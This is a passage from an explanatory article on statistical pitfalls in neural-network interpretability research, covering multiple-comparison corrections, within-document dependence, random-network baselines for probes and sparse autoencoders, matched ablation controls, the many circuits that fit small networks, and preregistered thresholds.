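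The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 10,240 tests and an overall error rate of 5%, each p-value must be below 0.05/10,240, or about 0.000005, which requires a correlation of about 0.31. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) applies a correction of this kind to search for neurons that respond to particular concepts. The number of tests has to include everything the researcher tried, even the layers, averages and subsets left out of the paper.

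A simple alternative is to search in half of the documents and test only the best candidate in the other half. The second half then involves only one comparison, so the ordinary threshold applies. It also gives a fairer estimate of the effect size, because the best score in a large search is usually partly due to luck.

More data shrinks chance correlations. With 20,000 independent tokens, the largest of the 10,240 chance correlations would be below 0.03. More data does not remove confounds such as the one in the constructed example.

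### Why tokens from one document are not independent

These calculations assumed that tokens are independent, but tokens from the same document are related. They share a subject, an author and a format, the same words recur, and the network computes neighbouring gate values from almost the same context. If one recipe happens to have short words and open gates, its tokens all repeat that coincidence and are not independent evidence of a link between the two.

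A rough formula gives the number of independent tokens that a sample is worth:

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ(g) × ρ(s))

N is the total number of tokens and m the number per document. The two ρ's are the shares of variance that lie between documents, one for the gate value and one for the candidate meaning. In an invented but not extreme case, ten documents have 20 tokens each and both shares are one half. The 200 tokens are equivalent to 200/5.75, or about 35, independent tokens. Taking 2,000 tokens from each of the same documents raises the total to 20,000 but the equivalent number only to about 40. The largest chance correlation among 10,240 would be around 0.6 in either sample, and only adding more documents would lower it.

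To get a realistic margin of error for a correlation, researchers can draw whole documents at random with replacement, recompute the correlation, and repeat this thousands of times. Jiang and Zhang did this with 30 documents and 5,000 repetitions. They also warn that results from the same model, corpus or selected set of components are not independent, so many agreeing results may amount to only a few replications.

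A related check pairs the gate values from one document with the surprisal values from another, position by position. This breaks any link between a token and its gate value but keeps the patterns within each document and any trend with position. A correlation that remains after this mismatch can't come from the gate's response to individual tokens.

### A second dataset

Running the same model on another corpus takes little more work than the first run. The second corpus should ideally be one where the confound is expected to behave differently, such as the stock records in the constructed example. The token classes, thresholds and selected gates should stay the same, because choosing them again could make a wrong interpretation appear to fit.

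Jiang and Zhang selected channels on Wikipedia text and then switched off the same channels on a more varied corpus. In the smallest model, this raised the loss on both corpora by 3.76 nats more than switching off an equal number of random channels. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the difference was 2.13 nats on Wikipedia and 1.64 on the varied corpus. They point out that this shows the selected channels matter on other text, but not that a new search there would select the same ones.

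A failure on the second dataset may narrow a claim instead of refuting it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that rephrasing a prompt tends to activate a different circuit for the same task. A circuit found with one phrasing can therefore be real without being the model's general method.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI interpretability has the same problem and a deeper one. The paper starts with a BERT model with random weights and finds "significant" correlations between the model's activity and the sentiment of 300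 film-review sentences.

A correction for multiple comparisons removes that result, but it does not help when an effect is far above chance and no larger than in a random network. In another experiment, the paper trained probes, simple classifiers that read one layer's vectors, to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 copies with random weights. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so a probe can presumably learn to recognise "terrible" and "wonderful". This probe therefore can't establish that BERT has learned anything about sentiment, though it may have.

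Some results do pass the baseline. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, although by much less than they beat simple guessing.

To turn the comparison into a p-value, researchers run the same analysis on B random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is too large to be useful for 10,240 separate tests. But a researcher can treat the whole search as a single test by comparing the largest correlation in the trained network with the largest in each random network.

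Randomising every weight is often too crude a test for a gate. A random network can't predict text, so the surprisal values would have to come from the trained one. A closer null model keeps the trained network and replaces only the gate's weights with random numbers of the same typical size. If the random gate's values still track surprisal, training the gate did not create the link, and its input already varied with surprisal. The table of frozen noise in Engram and the impossible recall task for SR-TTT follow the same logic for other claims.

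Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study of methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a network's decision. Many of these methods produced almost the same picture after the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. The pictures often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People find edges meaningful, so the pictures looked right whether or not they depended on the network.

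### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer, which forms it may take, and how to measure its errors. For a gate, the question might be what value it will take when the context changes. The permitted forms might be one rule based on surprisal and another based on token class. The error might be the squared difference between predicted and actual values. The researcher then reports the best rule, its remaining error, the uncertainty, and the result of running the same procedure on a null model.

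These tests separate four problems that need different remedies. An estimate can be off because of limited data, which larger samples and corrections address. All the permitted rules can fit badly, or several can fit equally well. The researcher may also have measured one thing and claimed another, for instance that a network uses some information because a probe can read it.

The proposal leaves the choice of questions to the researcher, so a badly chosen question can still produce a precise but useless answer. But even the simplest part of the proposal would change current practice. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that researchers who search for circuits seldom report uncertainty or check whether their results are stable.

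### Readable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders, which Lasy and colleagues used to find the topics in an expert, have become the main test case for random baselines. They approximate a network's internal vector x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z(m)d(m)

The d's are the directions of the features, usually many more than x has entries, and the z's are the amounts of each, which the autoencoder computes from x. Training typically minimises

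‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z(m)|)

where x̂ is the approximation. The first term rewards accuracy. The second, weighted by λ, pushes most of the z's to zero, so that only a few directions describe any one token.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from example texts, then judged whether the tokens marked in other texts matched that description. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones.

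This may reflect a weak evaluation more than a failure of the autoencoders. Features that respond to a single word are the easiest to describe and test, and a random network has plenty of them. Two results from Heap and colleagues support this explanation. When they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so that nothing in the input identified the word, the scores fell almost to chance. In trained networks, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. The average score doesn't show this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude only that high average scores don't guarantee learned features, and they recommend measuring how abstract the features are.

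Better measures may not solve the problem. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made part of the autoencoder random. They compared it with fully trained autoencoders on several measures:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of written descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
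| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last two measures don't depend on written descriptions, so single-word features are a less obvious explanation here. But in one version, the "random" directions could move during training as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Such an autoencoder can learn a lot, because a direction could reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, while random directions in this model's space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The scores may also be close because there are 73,728 features to choose from, and some random ones will match a given concept fairly well by luck.

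Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, which activates a fixed number of features per example, recovered 43% of the features, and nearly all of the features when they were equally common. So autoencoders can find real features, but approximating the data well does not show that an autoencoder has found them.

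### Interventions with controls of matched size

Removing components almost always does some damage, so the damage supports an interpretation only if it exceeds what a comparable intervention would cause. The control for an ablation should remove an equal number of other components that are from similar layers and in use on the same inputs. For a patch, *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) lists established controls such as random directions of the same length, noise of the same magnitude and shuffled positions.

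Jiang and Zhang's study shows why a random control may not be enough. In the newer Mamba-2 models, channels are grouped into heads, and the channels in each head share a gate. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, about 5% of heads opened specifically for the beginning-of-text marker, and switching them off harmed predictions after the marker much more than switching off random heads did. But switching off another set, which Jiang and Zhang chose by highest activation and which shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first, had at least as large an effect. The comparison with random heads was therefore not enough to identify the first set as the circuit for the start of a text.

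They also changed the same heads in two ways. Disturbing the part of the gate that varies with the token raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats (17% higher perplexity). Suppressing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, which multiplies perplexity by at least 4.5. The gate's pattern had helped locate important heads, but the pattern itself seems to contribute little to their importance. Ablating the whole head would not have revealed this.

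### How many explanations can pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or checking whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

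The researchers first looked for circuits that give the right answers on their own, and found 85 perfect ones. For each circuit, they counted the ways to label its neurons as logical operations consistent with the neurons' activity. The average was 535.8, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

They then reversed the search, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps under intervention. They tested only two candidate algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

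As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a somewhat larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

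These counts overstate the disagreement, because two explanations count as different even if they place the same algorithm in slightly different neurons. The networks are also tiny, and nobody can repeat the full count in a language model. But Jiang and Zhang's two sets of heads suggest that the problem does not disappear in larger models.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network. Someone who wants to predict or control the network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so reliably, but someone who claims to have found how it works needs stronger evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests two remedies. If the data are compatible with many explanations, researchers can restrict the forms of explanation they accept. If the network contains several mechanisms that would each be sufficient, they need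 more targeted interventions, such as disabling two candidate circuits separately and then together.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

All these tests leave room for judgement about what counts as a pass. Preregistration removes much of that judgement by fixing the hypotheses, measures and thresholds before the data exist. In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) also wrote the conclusions in advance, one for each possible outcome. Xun recorded a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

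The study used a transformer with 25.7 million parameters that answers questions about cause and effect. In some test problems, a third variable distorts the observed correlation. The model's answers to these problems tend to follow the correlation, although its activations contain information about the true effect. Xun wanted to find where the model fails to use this information and then make the model use it.

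Finding the place worked. Replacing activations there restored an average of 89% of the missing behaviour, and the threshold was 50%. The next stage used a gate that was supposed to recognise the distorted problems and let a correction through. Two of its results, with their thresholds, were:

| Measure | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining pull towards the misleading correlation | at most 0.08 | 0.382 |
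| Gate opens on ordinary problems | at most 2% | 6.9–7.3% |

The individual records showed that the gate had opened in none of the 2,400 cases that needed it, so the model had never received the correction. Xun had first interpreted the results to mean that the correction disturbed the model without helping it. The gate had seemed safe in calibration, but on only 40 problems, nine of them of the relevant kind. Counting how often a gate opens on the inputs it is meant for takes almost no work and would have exposed the fault.

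Xun then registered a second experiment without the gate. The pull fell from 0.382 to 0.311 with the correction at half strength and to 0.264 at full strength, still far from the threshold. Without a fixed threshold, Xun could easily have presented this as a partial success. The rules also excluded the planned follow-up, so Xun did not run it.

Preregistration did not prevent the first misinterpretation, which Xun corrected by looking at the records. It also can't extend the results beyond what the experiment covers, which is a single small model and artificial problems. A hash proves only that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, so the evidence for the order of events is only as reliable as the log.

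A good threshold is based on effect size, because with enough data even a trivial correlation becomes statistically significant. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) set the smallest effect that would matter in advance, then decided each prediction by comparing the whole confidence interval with that value.

### What strict tests cost, and what to report

Strict tests reject some true claims. Suppose a gate's true correlation with surprisal is 0.25. In a sample of 200 independent tokens, it would pass the corrected threshold of 0.31 only about one time in six. With 2,000 tokens, the threshold drops to 0.10 and the gate would almost certainly pass. Using more documents is therefore better than loosening the threshold.

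Other tests can also mislead. A component that detects a particular word may do no better than its counterpart in a random network. An ablation can miss a component that has a backup. Wu, Tonin and Cevher studied circuits that work well on average but seem to fail badly on individual examples, and argue that the worst scores often come from how researchers define the score. Researchers who require success on every example could therefore discard a good circuit.

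Researchers also need room to explore, since they can't preregister a test of an idea they haven't had yet. Leavitt and Morcos regard intuition as an indispensable first step. Researchers can still explore freely if they say which results are exploratory. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) gives every analysis one of four labels: preregistered, planned after earlier results but with the decision rule written down before running, exploratory, or pilot. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists each registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, and never counts an unscorable prediction as a pass.

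Jiang and Zhang's failed predictions show why such a list is useful. They expected at least three of four existing measures to select largely the same components as their own, with an overlap above 0.4. The overlap was between 0.07 and 0.15, not far above the 0.05 expected by chance. Which components count as responding to the start of a text therefore depends on the measure, and the successful ablations alone would not have revealed this.

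The final report should state the claim as it stands after the tests. For the gate in the constructed example, that would be: "On the first corpus, gate value correlates with surprisal at 0.80. The correlation is zero within each token class and reverses on the second corpus. The gate distinguishes names and numbers from connecting words, but we have not tested whether it responds to the words themselves or to something else that separates the two classes."
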